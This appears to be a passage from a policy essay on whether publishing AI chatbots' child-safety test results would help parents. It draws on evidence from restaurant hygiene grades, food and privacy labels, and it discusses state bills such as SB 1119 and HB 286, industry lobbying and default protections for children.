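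Restaurant hygiene grades are the best-known success of public disclosure. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illness. The health improvement wasn't fully explained by customers switching to cleaner restaurants, which suggests that restaurants also became cleaner.

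The size of the health benefit is in dispute. Jin and Leslie estimated that restaurant hygiene grading cut hospitalisations by 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader argued that a large salmonella outbreak in southern California just before grading began had distorted the comparison. They found the same apparent improvement in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. Jin and Leslie replied in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). Higher inspection scores may also partly reflect some inspectors becoming more generous.

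A good reputation doesn't seem to make hygiene grades unnecessary. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, but that franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation. Posted grades still produced a significant improvement. Likewise, a well-known AI brand might give parents some assurance, but results for a particular chatbot might still be useful.

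When disclosure is voluntary, it is hard to know what a missing disclosure means. Maricopa County, Arizona, lets restaurants decide whether to post their inspection grades online. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues found that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade, and that the better A-grade restaurants were less likely to post than the weaker A-grade ones. A customer who assumed that every restaurant without a posted grade was dirty would have avoided some of the cleanest.

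A simple grade can also lead people to assume things it doesn't measure. Kang's *Effect of Information on Consumer Perception* found that diners in New York gave restaurants with an A higher ratings for food, decor and service, and that the letter had a larger effect than the underlying inspection score. Well-run restaurants may do better at everything, but the letter's larger effect suggests that diners were responding partly to the label. A parent who saw an A for a chatbot's handling of self-harm could similarly assume that it was safe in every other way.

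Nutrition labels have had a much smaller effect on what people choose. A 2025 Cochrane review by Natasha Clarke and colleagues found that calorie labels reduced the energy in the food people selected by 1.8% on average, or about 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. A 2019 meta-analysis by Siyi Shangguan and colleagues, which covered 60 studies of several kinds of food label, found a larger reduction of 6.6% in energy intake.

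Shangguan and colleagues also looked at how manufacturers responded, and found that labelling was associated with a 64% reduction in products' artificial trans fat and a 9% reduction in sodium, though only a handful of studies measured either. When a manufacturer changes its recipe, customers who never read the label benefit too. This may be the most encouraging precedent for chatbots, because a child whose parents read nothing would still benefit if the company made its model safer.

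Apple's privacy labels are a closer comparison, because app developers write them and users see them in the app store. In 2022 Simon Koch and colleagues recorded the data that 1,687 iPhone apps sent when opened but not used. At least 276 (16%) sent data that their labels didn't mention, and ordinary use might have revealed more. The same year, Shikun Zhang and colleagues published interviews with 24 iPhone users, who found the labels' terms and layout confusing and didn't see how the labels related to their privacy settings. The interviews help explain why people might ignore the labels, but they don't show how often a label changes which app someone downloads.

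In their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied why some disclosure policies work better than others. They concluded that the information has to fit into people's existing routines. Customers need to see it in a form they can use when they are deciding, and the company needs to notice their response. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets these conditions well, but a child safety policy on a company's website doesn't, because few parents go there before a child installs an app.

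### How little research measures what parents do

There is little evidence on AI products, and most of it doesn't measure behaviour. Common Sense Media's *Protecting Kids in the AI Era* says the organisation's ratings, research and other resources reach more than 150 million users worldwide every year. That figure includes people who read film reviews, and it doesn't show how many parents chose a different chatbot as a result.

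Buffone and Froehlig report in *Shaping Youth Safety Legislation* that fewer than 1% of minors on the messaging apps Discord and Snapchat have a parent who uses the platform's monitoring tools. They work for CLARA, a startup concerned with AI risk and youth safety, so they may have a commercial interest in the subject. Parents might also use controls more on chatbots than on messaging apps. But if the figure is even roughly right, most children will go without any safeguard that parents have to switch on.

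Researchers could test whether parents act on chatbots' failure rates by showing the rates in the app store to some parents, chosen at random, and not to others. They could then compare which chatbots the families installed, which settings they used and how often the children had harmful conversations three months later. A survey that only asks parents whether they want more information can't show whether they would act on it, because people often say they want information they don't later use.

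### Reviewers, schools and reporters

Disclosure could protect many children even if few parents act on it. Suppose a company publishes a poor test result and 5% of parents move their children to a chatbot that fails half as often. If those children are typical, total failures fall by 2.5%. If the company instead halves its own failure rate, total failures fall by 50%. Even a one-in-twenty chance that publication prompts the company to do this would match the expected benefit of parents switching.

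Companies do respond to intermediaries such as journalists. In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors. A senator opened an investigation and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children*. The America First Policy Institute notes that Meta removed the passage after journalists asked about it. In Semafor's *Uncommon bonds*, a Meta spokesperson blamed "erroneous and inconsistent" notes in the document and said the company's policies prohibited content that sexualises children.

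Reuters worked from an internal document, so this isn't evidence that mandatory publication works. But a law like HB 286 could have made such reporting more effective, because Meta would have had to describe publicly how it protected children. If it had described the permissive rule, critics could have objected before a child had such a conversation. If it had claimed to follow a stricter rule, the internal document would have been evidence that the claim was false.

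Legislators also use the work of intermediaries. Fiefia, citing Common Sense Media, told the Utah House that 72% of teenagers had tried a companion chatbot. Schools could use this work particularly effectively, because one official may choose software for thousands of pupils and can question the supplier before signing a contract. Common Sense Media says it reaches more than 100,000 schools a year.

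These readers would be more effective if companies reported results from the same tests. MacKenzie, in *ARI Calls for AI Evaluations on Kids Safety at CAISI, NIST*, describes a report in which Americans for Responsible Innovation asks federal agencies to develop national evaluations of chatbots' safety for minors. The group found that existing and proposed safeguards mostly limit children's exposure through age checks and parental controls, and that few address how the model behaves. A common test would let a rating body rank chatbots without reconciling each company's methods.

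### The rules that industry prefers

The technology policy think tank ITIF makes a case for relying on parents. Its paper *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) recommends transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls instead of bans, government time limits or age checks for everyone. Ambrose argues that families differ and that a feature that harms one child may help another. Teenagers may also have good reasons to discuss their health or sexuality in private, especially if their parents would react badly.

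Ambrose is sceptical of warning labels, which most users ignore and many children don't understand. This is consistent with the evidence on labels, but the same objection applies to much of the information parents would need to make informed choices. The clearest disclosure duty Ambrose recommends is for paid content in a chatbot's answers. Ambrose doesn't propose that companies publish how often their safeguards fail, so parents might adjust the controls without knowing how well they work.

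Some industry-backed bills could also exempt popular products. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* described similar bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots that are part of another service, which could include products from Google and Meta. Several also limited lawsuits by families. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing there.

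Transformer doesn't show that Google wrote the exemptions, and neither the company nor the bills' sponsors answered questions about them. A representative of Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he hadn't seen a model bill and that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when lawmakers discussed individual provisions. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* supports federal rules on how chatbots interact with minors, including bans on gamified rewards and protocols for questions about self-harm. Those rules could make a chatbot safer, but they wouldn't give parents information about how often it breaks them.

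Companion chatbots are hard to define in law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* explains that a law based on the ability to hold a conversation may cover tutoring and wellness tools that aren't meant to be companions. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* reports that industry groups made a similar complaint about an earlier California bill. But whether a chatbot is part of another service has little to do with the danger, because a lonely teenager can have the same conversation in a social media app as in a separate chatbot app.

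An exemption can also mislead parents who try to compare products, because they would find safety information about the companies the law covers and none about the others. In Jin, Luca and Martin's laboratory game, many people were too trusting of those who disclosed nothing, and some parents might make the same mistake.

### When the parent isn't there

A parent's careful choice of chatbot protects a child only if the child uses that chatbot. J.F. found Character.AI himself. A girl in the same lawsuit first saw it at nine, when an older child showed it to her at a youth group. She used it for almost two years before her mother found out. Better safety reports wouldn't have helped her mother during that time, because she didn't know she had a decision to make.

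Default settings can protect these children. Under SB 1119, the time limits and other defaults stay in place if a child's account isn't linked to a parent's. A company that doesn't determine users' ages must apply most of the protections to everyone. The law also requires companies to promote their parental controls, and to test by 2028 whether parents and children can find and use the safety features. These tests would measure behaviour, which most research on AI disclosure hasn't done, but the law doesn't require companies to publish the results.

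Parental alerts are harder to design. The America First Policy Institute wants parents to be able to receive summaries of conversations, or immediate alerts when certain words appear. Ambrose worries about cases where the parent is the problem. A teenager who expects a parent to read everything may also stop asking for help. SB 1119 is more cautious. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent, if doing so doesn't put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

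Children can also get around the defaults. Ambrose points out that they can evade time limits by opening more accounts or using someone else's. SB 1119 lets companies rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store, so a company may treat a child who borrows a parent's phone as an adult. The time limits would then not apply, and no parent would get an alert.
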